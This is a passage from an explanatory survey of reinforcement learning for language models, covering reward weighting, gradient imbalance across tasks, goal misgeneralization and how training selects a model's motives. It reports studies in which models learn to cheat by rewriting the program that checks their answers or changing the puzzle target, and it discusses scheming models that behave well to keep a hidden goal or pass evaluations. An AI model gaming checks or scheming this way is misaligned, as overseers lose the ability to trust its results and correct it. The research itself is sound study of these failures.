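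Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found that the effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on the kind of reward. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on noisy scores from a reward model, leaving out the division raised its win rate on a benchmark of general instructions from 48.7 to 52.6 percent. Leaving it out made little difference on mathematics problems with exact yes-or-no rewards.

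DARA is therefore more reliable with exact checks. If one answer in a hundred breaks a length limit, that answer really is too long, and a larger weight helps the model learn from one of the few failures left. Density is not a useful measure for a reward model, because a reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. Nearly every group then counts as active, even when the differences are meaningless. DARA would treat this noisy reward as the densest one and give it no extra weight, but it would not reduce the noise.

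## Equal weights and equal shares of training with unequal results

A developer who trains one model on several tasks can give every task the same share of the data or every reward the same weight, but neither choice guarantees that the tasks influence the model equally. Researchers found this problem in models trained to play video games before they found it in language models.

### Fifty-seven games and one network

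In Pong, an Atari game, a program earns −1, 0 or 1 point per step, while in Ms. Pac-Man it can earn hundreds or thousands. A program that learns both games tends to concentrate on the one with the bigger scores. Van Hasselt and Hessel (2018) explain in *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* that the traditional fix was to clip every reward to between −1 and 1. But clipping changes the goal. In Ms. Pac-Man a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost 200 to 1,600, but after clipping each is worth 1. The program then ate pellets and did not chase ghosts, because only the number of rewards counted.

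Clipping didn't give the games equal influence on training either, because the size of an update depends on the return, which adds up many rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 100, while a reward of 1 every hundred steps gives about 1 on average. The return also grows as the program gets better at a game, so no fixed correction can work throughout training.

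Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, corrected for all of this during training. Their method, PopArt, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game and computes the updates from (G − μ)/σ, where G is the return. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions of the return stay the same. They trained each network on 57 Atari games at once. The table gives the median score across the games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100.

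| Rewards | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7 | 110.7 |
| Unclipped | 0.3 | 107.0 |

Without clipping or PopArt, the network learned nothing on at least half of the games. The average return exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling, so the size and density of the rewards largely determined which games the network learned. PopArt rescales returns and predicts them separately for each game. A network with separate predictions but no rescaling did slightly worse than the ordinary one, so PopArt's improvement came from the rescaling.

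### Equal sampling, unequal gradients

GRPO rescales rewards within each rollout group, which might give tasks with equal shares of the data about equal influence. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*. They trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on two sets of tasks. One set combined programming problems, a number puzzle called Countdown, the MATH collection of mathematics problems and questions about financial reports. The other contained only mathematics: simple arithmetic, MATH and a harder collection called DeepScaleR. Every task in a set was equally likely to supply each prompt, and every task gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise.

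Wu and colleagues then measured each task's gradient, which is the change to the network that the task's answers would produce on their own. The gradient's length, or norm, measures the size of that change. A gradient estimated from one batch contains random error, which adds up over a huge number of parameters when the length is squared. They therefore split each batch in half and estimated the squared length by taking the inner product of the two halves' gradients, because independent errors cancel on average. To save computation, they used only one layer near the end of the network, after checking on one model that earlier layers gave the same ranking of tasks.

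For the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for MATH. In the mathematics set, the squared norm for arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the other tasks. The norms themselves differ by factors of up to about 3.9 and 5.7.

Suppose the arithmetic gradient has a length of 5.7, the other two gradients each have a length of 1, and all three are at right angles. Their average has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the arithmetic gradient and 0.17 with each of the others, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The update is almost entirely in the arithmetic direction, although each task supplied a third of the prompts.

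It is less clear how much this hurts the other tasks. If the gradients for arithmetic and MATH are at right angles, a small step for arithmetic neither helps nor harms MATH. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that gradients from different tasks are nearly at right angles in reinforcement learning, because comparing answers within a group removes much of what they have in common. The remaining harm would come through the learning rate, which sets the size of every step. A developer has to keep it low enough for the task with the largest gradients, so the others learn slowly. Wu and colleagues make this argument, but they didn't train a model with equalized gradients to see whether the neglected tasks would improve.

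### Larger gradients did not mean more learning

The imbalance matters because the tasks with the largest gradients did not always have the most left to learn. Wu and colleagues measured learning as the average reward over the next 25 or 75 steps minus the average over the same number of previous steps. Programming had the largest gradient in its set but among the lowest gains. Arithmetic still had the largest gradient in the second half of training, when its gains were the lowest.

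A task can have a large gradient but little room for improvement. Suppose one task's remaining loss is 50x² and another's is 0.5x², where x is the distance from the best setting of the network. The first task has a slope of 1 at x = 0.01, where 0.005 of loss remains, and the second has the same slope at x = 1, where 0.5 remains. The gradients are equal, but the second task has 100 times as much loss left to remove. Within each task, however, the gradient shrinks as the loss does. Wu and colleagues give a general version of this argument, and their measurements fit it. GRPO may add to the mismatch, since dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the gradient of a task that the model has nearly mastered.

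The researchers also sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, while keeping every task's share at 10 percent or more. The average score fell in five of six comparisons, though it should have risen if gradient size showed where training improves scores most. In the mathematics set, the largest model's score rose from 99.2 to 99.6 percent on arithmetic but fell from 41.4 to 34.2 percent on DeepScaleR, and its average fell from 69.7 to 66.0 percent.

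Some of these differences are probably noise. One mild version of the sampling rule kept the tasks' shares almost equal, yet the Llama model's average was 2.9 points below its score with exactly equal shares. Wu and colleagues claim only that gradient size is an unreliable guide to learning, and the results support that.

They also looked for a cause of the imbalance and ruled out several candidates.

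- **Advantage.** Within a task, larger advantages went with larger gradients. Between tasks, the same average advantage went with very different gradients, much smaller for MATH than for the financial questions.
- **Accuracy.** Gradients shrank as a task's accuracy rose, but easier tasks didn't consistently have larger or smaller gradients than harder ones.
- **Length.** The financial questions had long prompts, averaging 1,162 tokens, and large gradients. Arithmetic had the shortest prompts, at 105 tokens, and the largest gradients in its set. The length of the answers explained no more.

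The update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. If advantages don't explain the imbalance, the tasks must differ in the size of those gradients or in how similar the gradients' directions are across answers. Arithmetic answers may resemble one another enough for their gradients to add up instead of canceling, but nobody has shown this.

### When equal shares of prompts are not equal shares of signal

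Equal sampling can also fail because groups in which every answer earns the same reward contribute no gradient. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, logic puzzles and ARC, a test of inferring rules from examples. With equal sampling, Countdown improved while the other two lagged. ARC also produced many more groups with identical rewards than the logic puzzles did.

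Suppose 80 percent of ARC groups and 20 percent of Countdown groups give no signal. If a developer samples the tasks equally and discards those groups, ARC supplies 20 percent of the remaining groups. To give it half, the developer must sample ARC four times as often. Ramesh and colleagues automated this correction and also gave more weight to tasks with low rewards or slow improvement. Giving more weight only to tasks with low rewards worked badly because nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst, and the model hardly trained on Countdown.

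In an experiment with nine tasks, their method raised accuracy on the weakest task by 16 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. The setting that achieved this gain also gave lower average accuracy than milder settings. *ASTOR* (2026) applies a similar approach to programming tasks, setting each task's share of the batch by an estimate of how useful training on it would be.

### The covariance law for several rewards

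The tasks in these experiments used separate prompts. When several rewards score the same answer, one objective can get worse because of the others, even if its own reward never changes. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives a condition for when this happens. The condition extends the covariance between choice and reward that leads to matching.

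Let s(y) be the combined score of answer y, and r_m(y) its reward for one objective, such as accuracy. A small training step of size η changes the probability of each answer from p(y) to

p⁺(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(η s(y)).

For small η, the new probability is approximately p(y) · [1 + η(s(y) − E[s])], where E[s] is the average score. Answers that score above average become more likely. Multiplying by r_m and summing over all answers gives the change in the average reward for the objective:

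change in E[r_m] ≈ η · Cov(r_m, s).

An objective therefore improves if its reward tends to be higher on answers with a higher combined score, and gets worse if its reward tends to be lower on them. With several prompts, the covariance is an average over the prompts. If s is a weighted sum of rewards with weights λⱼ, then

Cov(r_m, s) = Σⱼ λⱼ Cov(r_m, rⱼ).

The sum includes the objective's covariance with itself, which is its variance and never negative. Only the other rewards can make the total negative.

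Suppose a model gives a long, correct answer to a problem half the time and a short, wrong guess the other half. The covariance between accuracy and the score is then 0.5 × 0.5 × (score of the long answer − score of the short answer). In the last row, only the short answer earns a third reward, for clear layout.

| Weights: accuracy, brevity, clarity | Long answer's score | Short answer's score | Covariance of accuracy with the score |
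|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.083 |

When weight moves from the accuracy reward to the brevity reward, accuracy declines at every step instead of rising, even though every correct answer still earns its reward. The last row shows that accuracy can also decline under equal weights when two easy rewards favor the same wrong answer.

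The decline also compounds, because each step adds η times the difference in scores to the log-odds of the short answer. With equal weights and η = 0.3, each step adds 0.1, so a model that starts at 80 percent accuracy falls to 50 percent after about 14 steps and to 20 percent after about 28.

This example is extreme because its answers are never both brief and accurate. If half of the answers are correct, accuracy has a variance of 0.25. If its covariance with brevity is −0.05, accuracy declines only when brevity has more than five times its weight. The covariances also shift as the policy changes, so an objective can improve early in training and decline later under the same weights.

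### Where accuracy fell and where it did not

Lu and Jiang trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and gave every answer three yes-or-no rewards. Accuracy required a correct final answer. Clarity required a marked final answer and visible steps, and a model could meet the steps requirement by writing words such as "first" and "then." Conciseness required an answer shorter than the average length of all answers so far in training, so the standard tightened as answers got shorter.

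The study compared nine existing ways of combining objectives. Five combined the rewards into one score, the simplest by adding them with equal weights, and four combined the gradients. The study counted an objective as suffering interference if it fell from its peak by more than 15 percent of its range while another improved.

With equal weights, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model's accuracy rose from 2 percent to a peak of about 50 percent, then fell to 36 percent. Over the whole run, its answers shrank from 989 tokens to 113 and its clarity rose to 99 percent. When the model trained on accuracy alone, it finished at 53.5 percent, 6 points below its peak instead of 14. Most of the fall therefore came from adding the other rewards.

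Lu and Jiang tested ten methods, including their own, on three small models, for a total of 30 runs. Interference occurred in 19 runs and always hurt accuracy. Eighteen of those runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On the third model, Qwen3-1.7B, eight methods improved all three objectives, one failed to learn, and only the equal-weight sum caused interference.

Larger models split similarly. Accuracy fell from 67 to 51 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 74 to 51 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model, but rose from 31 to 80 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Qwen3's answers shortened to about 650 tokens, compared with about 100 for the models that lost accuracy, so they may still have been long enough for it to reason.

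Lu and Jiang offer a more general explanation, in which training can stall near a solution that favors the easy objectives if the starting model rarely gives the best answer. They couldn't measure the quantities involved because that would take too much computation for a model of this size.

The covariance law explains these results less well than it explains the two-answer example. It did fit a test of instruction following, where helpfulness had a negative covariance with the score on 42 percent of prompts and fell slightly while obedience to the instructions improved. But on MATH-500, accuracy fell by 14 points even though it had a negative covariance with the score on almost no prompts.

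Lu and Jiang answer that the law describes only a single small step. This doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell, because small gains at each step should add up over training. But real steps are larger and noisier than the law assumes, and a change made for one prompt also affects others. The covariances also came from the 300 training problems and the accuracies from 100 test problems, so the model may have kept improving on problems it had seen while getting worse at new ones.

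Direct conflict between gradients doesn't explain the fall either. The gradients of the three objectives mostly pointed in slightly similar directions at first and moved toward right angles during training, so a developer who checked only for opposing gradients would have missed the problem.

### Raising a weight when the covariance is low

Lu and Jiang built a controller called COVER on the covariance law. At each step it measures how each reward covaries with the weight that the update gives to each answer, and keeps a running average c. If c is below a target c*, the controller changes the objective's weight λ according to

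log λ ← log λ + (learning rate) · (c* − c).

If c meets the target, the weight stays the same. Weights never go down, although an objective's share of the total weight falls when another weight rises. The table shows how different accuracy targets affect the small Qwen2.5 base model, averaged over three runs.

| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final conciseness | Answer length in tokens |
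|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

With a target of 0.40, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but the answers also became longer. Accuracy was still well below the 0.535 the model reached when trained on accuracy alone.

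The covariance for accuracy was usually between 0.05 and 0.16, and setting a target within that range made no difference. The covariance never reached targets of 0.20 or more, so the controller raised the weight on accuracy at every step. In these runs COVER therefore worked more like a schedule that steadily favors accuracy than a feedback controller. A fixed weight of 74 percent might have worked as well. Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights only on instruction following, where the model trained with COVER followed instructions slightly better but was slightly less helpful than one trained with COVER's average weights.

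COVER also slowed a decline in programming, where the share of working programs fell by 9 points instead of 14. It failed on summarization, where one reward was for coverage, or how much of a reference summary's wording the model's summary reproduced. The summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and coverage collapsed because the controller raised its weight too slowly. That weight eventually reached 68 percent of the total, but coverage didn't recover.

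### An accurate reward can teach slowly

A reward may rank every answer correctly and still have little influence. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which measures how far apart the rewards are for answers the current policy is likely to give. Suppose a policy gives a good answer and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance is 0.25 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Plain policy-gradient training pushes toward the good answer one-fiftieth as strongly with the second reward model as with the first.

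Razin and colleagues proved a general limit. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is that of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The limit applies to the true quality of the answers as well as to the reward used in training.

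They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained five reward models that ranked between 59 and 66 percent of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. A sixth ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers scores that were closer together. All six used the same overall scale. True quality rose much more slowly with the sixth model than with the less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate models improved true quality more than training directly on the true reward.

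After one pass, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The negative correlation is partly due to the sixth model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94, though six reward models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the inaccurate models, true quality leveled off sooner and could then decline as the policy exploited their errors.

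Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward. In a further experiment, which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model. For a yes-or-no reward, the variance is p(1 − p), the same factor that slows the learning of rare behaviors.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes up for squeezed scores, but only in groups where no other reward varies.

### What a count of rewards leaves out

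Frequency alone would not have predicted influence in any of these experiments. Wu and colleagues gave their tasks equal shares of the prompts and found a 33-fold difference in squared gradient norms. Lu and Jiang gave three rewards equal weight on every answer, but one objective declined. Razin and colleagues changed only the spacing between scores, which changed the speed of learning.

Under the covariance law, frequency still matters because each kind of prompt contributes to the average covariance in proportion to its share of the data. A larger share can strengthen an effect, but it can't reverse the effect on those prompts. Suppose a model refuses half of all dangerous requests. Refusing earns a safety reward with weight 0.4, and complying earns a helpfulness reward with weight 0.6. As in the two-answer example, the covariance of safety with the score is −0.05 on these requests. Raising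 their share from 1 to 10 percent of the data would make the push against refusing ten times as strong. To strengthen refusals, the developer would have to change the weights or stop rewarding helpfulness on those requests.

Raising the weight doesn't always help either. In one of Lu and Jiang's experiments, a harmlessness reward was 0.999 before training and had almost no covariance with the score. COVER raised its weight at every step, until it reached about 70 percent of the total, and harmlessness remained at 0.999. The reward came from a classifier that detected toxic language, which the model hardly ever produced, so nearly every answer got the same reward and the larger weight made no difference.

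## The coin at the end of the level: which goal is learned when two earn the same reward

If two goals earn the same reward in every training episode, no choice of weights can favor one over the other. A developer who looks only at the training results also can't tell which one the policy has learned. The difference shows up later, when the two goals call for different actions.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of this in deep reinforcement learning. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall, and learned to reach the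 coin reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Here the wrong goal was a proxy goal, which earned reward in training because it coincided with the intended goal. The reward was correct throughout, unlike the racing boat's score, which was a poor measure of racing.

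The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated the reward to come, and the two had learned different proxies. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. But when the researchers let the character pass through the wall, the actor kept moving it right all 114 times it reached the wall, past the spot where the critic's estimates were highest.

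### Random coins in 2 percent of the levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. When just 2 percent of the levels were like this, the agents missed the coin far less often in testing, and larger shares reduced the misses further. They also worked out how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Even the agent that had only seen coins at the end of the level touched the coin somewhat more often than that, so it didn't ignore the coin completely.

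Two percent of 100,000 levels is still 2,000 levels, and the agent had time for about 2,000 steps on each. An agent that always runs right also hits some of the randomly placed coins by accident, so training can reinforce those successes.

A preference for a location lasted longer in another game, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. If the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. The agents relied on location until the region was quite large, probably because the mistake reduced their reward only slightly, whereas a CoinRun agent that misses the coin gets no reward. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, a mouse that heads for the corner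 and reaches nearby cheese ten steps late loses about 1 percent of the reward.

In Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to collect the keys displayed in its inventory at the edge of the screen.

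### Frequent rewards and frequent conflicts

Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn a proxy more easily than the intended goal if the proxy depends on simpler features or is denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often. They compare this with evolution, which selects for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. In Keys and Chests, an agent can't open a chest without first picking up a key, so it picks up at least as many keys as it opens chests. Early in training, when it mostly wanders, it probably picks up more.

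None of their experiments varied density while holding everything else constant, so this remains a conjecture. One experiment shows that density can't be the whole explanation. They trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Yellow objects and lines had earned exactly the same rewards in training, so the preference for color must have come from the network or the training algorithm.

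How often each goal earns a reward is a separate matter from how often the goals conflict, meaning that pursuing the proxy earns less than pursuing the intended goal. The two-option program shows which matters more. It shifts toward the option with the higher average reward, at a speed proportional to the difference. Let a be the average reward for seeking the coin and b the average reward for just running right. Levels where both succeed add the same amount to a and b, so they cancel out. What remains is

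a − b = c · d,

where c is the share of levels in which the goals conflict and d is the average reward that running right loses in those levels.

For example, suppose that running right hits a randomly placed coin half the time and that seeking the coin always succeeds.

| Levels with a random coin | Running right succeeds | Seeking the coin succeeds | Relative training time for coin-seeking to rise from 10% to 50% |
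|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | never happens |
| 2% | 99% | 100% | 10 |
| 20% | 90% | 100% | 1 |

In the second row, running right earns the reward 99 times in 100, but coin-seeking still takes over if training lasts long enough. Adding more levels in which both goals succeed would only make conflicts rarer. How often the goals conflict, and how much reward is lost when they do, therefore decides which goal dominates in the long run. Density can still give a proxy a head start, because an agent may first learn to do what it often achieves. If conflicts are rare and training is short, the proxy may still dominate when training ends.

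Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* for training that stops slightly short of the optimum. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training can end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in levels without a conflict and at most 1 in each of the others. If the share of training levels with a conflict is no larger than ε, training can end with this policy, which can then fail badly if most deployment levels have a conflict.

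The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. In CoinRun with 2 percent random coins, an agent that ran right would have lost at most 2 percent of the reward, yet training mostly corrected this behavior. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found misgeneralization in simple grid worlds when they trained agents on randomly drawn levels. It was less common when an algorithm kept choosing levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result, but it still sometimes occurred.

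### When the goals never conflict

If two goals never conflict in training, their starting probabilities matter. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, each used with some probability, and let training change only those probabilities. They prove that every policy earning less than the best one eventually disappears. Among policies tied for the best, whichever starts out more common keeps growing more common relative to the others.

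The research group Geodesic applied this to motives in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*. In its setup, a model can complete a task to help or to get a high score. Both motives earn the same reward in training, but the score-seeking one leads to bad behavior elsewhere. If the model starts out acting on the helpful motive 6 percent of the time and the score-seeking motive 4 percent of the time, and otherwise fails, the helpful motive comes to dominate. Swapping the two figures makes the score-seeking motive dominate instead. The reward rises along the same curve in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell the two models apart from the reward.

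These calculations use average updates. Real training samples a limited number of answers, and Geodesic's simulations show that luck in the first few steps can then determine which of two equal options wins.

Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea of a mixture with a language model of 1 billion parameters. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each multiple-choice question and used example answers to teach the model to play two characters about equally often. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the opposite. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labeled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labeled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on the same questions labeled B.

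Training did not penalize answering the B questions. The model lost that behavior because it was tied to Bob, a character who earned no reward on A. Other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. But the researchers had built the two characters into the models, and the motives in an ordinary model may not be grouped so neatly.

### Which patterns of thought does training select?

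*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) proposes a general way to predict a model's motives from its training. It defines a cognitive pattern as any computation inside the network that influences its actions, such as a habit of grabbing trash when it comes into view. A pattern's influence is how much the model's behavior would change without it. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations behind actions that earn reward, so a pattern gains influence if the behavior it causes leads to the pattern being reinforced. Mallen compares the prediction to Bayesian reasoning, where how well a pattern's behavior scores is like the evidence, and how likely the network was to have the pattern in the first place is like the prior. In CoinRun, the evidence was the same for both goals, so the prior determined which one the network learned.

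Mallen describes three kinds of motive that could each earn the maximum reward for a coding agent scored by tests and a reward model. The agent could want reward itself, or something closely tied to being reinforced. It could scheme, meaning that it has some other long-term goal and behaves well so that training leaves that goal in place. Or it could have a mix of narrower drives, such as one for passing tests and another for sounding agreeable. The motive the developer intended may not earn the maximum, because if some of the tests are wrong, an agent that only wants to write correct code earns less than one that will also satisfy the faulty tests.

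The patchwork is close to the view of Alex Turner, another safety researcher, who argues that trained policies do not aim for reward. He compares reward to a chisel that carves habits into the network, which come into play in particular situations. Shard theory, which Turner helped develop, calls such situation-dependent influences shards and treats a model's values as a collection of them. On this view, training strengthened whatever made the CoinRun agent run right, because running right repeatedly came before reward, and the agent never had reward as its goal.

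Training on many different tasks should strengthen reward-seeking each time a new task appears, because an agent that works out what will be scored can do well immediately, before it has formed a narrow habit for that task. Mallen accepts this argument but sees ways it could fail. Developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one drive for each would be enough. Acting on habit may also be faster than reasoning about the grader, and models often finish training without discovering behavior that would have earned more reward.

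A policy might behave perfectly in training under either view, so we need a different kind of test. Mallen suggests credibly offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model whose goal is reward would accept, while one with a habit of helping might not. A schemer whose goal is to be deployed would probably refuse too, so a refusal wouldn't show that the model is safe.

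Mallen also warns that the approach may fail if early habits determine what the model tries later. If training punishes a form of cheating a few times early on, the model may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, turns the argument about variety into equations. It sorts a model's answers into those that involve reasoning about how to earn reward and those that don't. If p is the probability of the first kind, the average reward in one environment is

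p · a + (1 − p) · b,

where a is the average reward with such reasoning, or the reward-seeking skill, and b is the average reward without it, or the local skill. Both skills can improve with training, and either can in principle reach the maximum. If training follows the slope of this average, the log-odds of p, a and b change at rates proportional to

- for p: p(1 − p)(a − b)
- for a: λₐ · p · a(1 − a)
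- for b: λ_b · (1 − p) · b(1 − b)

The difference a − b is the skill gap, and reward-seeking spreads only while the gap is positive. The constants λₐ and λ_b, the learnabilities, measure how quickly each skill improves with practice. Each skill also improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so reward-seeking starts at a disadvantage if p is small. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a large enough advantage and the local skill catches up slowly, or if its own skill improves quickly enough to overtake the local one.

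Transfer changes the race when there are more environments. Suppose that there are n similar ones and that practice in one has a fraction t of its effect in each of the others. Every rate is then multiplied by

1 + (n − 1)t,

with a separate t for the tendency to reason about reward and for each of the two skills. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skills hardly transfer, more environments speed up reward-seeking and leave its rival almost unchanged. Beyond some critical number of environments, reward-seeking wins. When p starts out small, the equations imply that this number is roughly inversely proportional to p. A model that begins by reasoning about reward in one answer in 10,000 would need about ten times as many environments as one that begins at one in 1,000.

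In simulations with differing environments, the critical number also rose as the starting probability fell. This result assumed that reasoning about reward helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

No experiment has yet tested the model, and the post says the model's details shouldn't be taken too seriously. The post gives an example of reward-seeking reasoning that emerged in a real training run, but the example doesn't show that the number of environments caused it. The equations assume that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with doing it the other way, which the post calls unrealistic. The post proposes measuring skill gaps, learnability and transfer in small language models before applying the theory to large ones.

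In the comments, one reader wanted the model to include a cost for each skill, because reasoning about reward may not be worth developing if it works only when the agent already has good local skills. The same reader pointed out that arithmetic also transfers between environments without being a form of reward-seeking, so transfer alone can't define reward-seeking. Another argued that the post confuses whether an agent plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it could change. A third disputed the claim that an AI must reason about reward to deceive its developers, since an AI with some other mistaken goal might deceive them to achieve that goal. The author replied that an AI does need such reasoning if it wants to protect its goals from being changed by training, but might not need it if it only wants to pass an evaluation.

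### How many successes a rare behavior needs

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied a different behavior and measured the effect of a low starting probability, which the toy model only assumes. Small language models played a puzzle game in which a key usually opens a chest. The key works 80 percent of the time if the lock is normal, but in a few games the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. When the lock changes in 5 percent of games, the best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch tools. The researchers wrote all 9 million games in the models' earlier training data, so they could control how often a model had seen anyone switch in time.

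When the data showed timely switches often enough, reinforcement learning taught the models to switch when they should. When at most one decision in 232 showed the switch, none of 90 runs learned it. Training instead reduced the small probability the model had given the switch by between a quarter and a half. The key kept earning rewards, and the model hardly ever tried the hammer.

At intermediate levels, the results were nearly all or nothing. The test covered nine rules, each with its own obstacle and tools. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools under none of the rules, 53 under all nine and 19 under some. One run learned to switch under a rule where it had never tried the alternative tool during training, so it had learned a general habit. The toy model assumes this kind of transfer for reward-seeking.

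Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict a run's chances of success before it began by estimating how many rollout groups would contain at least one attempt that switched in time and won.

| Expected groups with a winning switch | Share of runs that learned to switch |
|---|---|
| about 10 | 1 in 10 |
| about 35 | half |
| about 80 | 9 in 10 |

The number of attempts was a worse predictor. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256, because several successful attempts in one group add little more learning than one. Zheng and colleagues' models, however, learned the format reward sooner in larger groups, so the best group size may depend on the task. The prediction also held for the switch that none of the 90 runs had learned. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly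 the predicted number.

The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and these settings, and some changes to the training method doubled or tripled it. The models had at most 85 million parameters. Still, the result refines the lesson of CoinRun. Training on levels where the two goals conflict teaches the intended behavior only if the model sometimes tries that behavior and succeeds. A model that runs right will reach a randomly placed coin fairly often by accident, but a model can fail with a key many times without ever picking up the hammer.

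### A few cheating examples before training

A small number of examples can also be enough to start an unwanted behavior. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the program that checks its answer in another, and it can edit both. It earns the reward if the check passes, so it can either solve the puzzle or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the check to accept any answer. The researchers separately recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle, but they didn't use this in training.

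The researchers first trained eight models with reinforcement learning without preparation, and only two learned to cheat. They then prepared the other models with worked examples from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. As developers commonly do, they kept only the examples that passed the check, which left 15,599. o4-mini had cheated in about 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, sometimes after failing to find a solution.

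The prepared models almost never cheated at first. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during reinforcement learning and over 96 percent in the final evaluation. Two smaller models stayed below 20 percent, and Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero.

The cheating examples probably caused the cheating, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. When Khalifa and colleagues repeated the same training without them, cheating stayed near zero and the model ended up solving about 78 percent of the puzzles. The examples also seem to have determined how the model cheated. After seeing them, it nearly always rewrote the check, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without examples always changed the target.

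Geodesic's equations suggest how cheating can stay rare early in training and take over later. Suppose that honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, because some puzzles are too hard, and that cheating always earns 1. While nearly all answers fail, training favors honest attempts over cheating as long as they are more than 1.25 times as common. But once the average reward approaches 0.8, honest attempts have almost no advantage over the average, while cheating still has an advantage of 0.2. If the model still cheats occasionally, continued training will favor cheating until it takes over.

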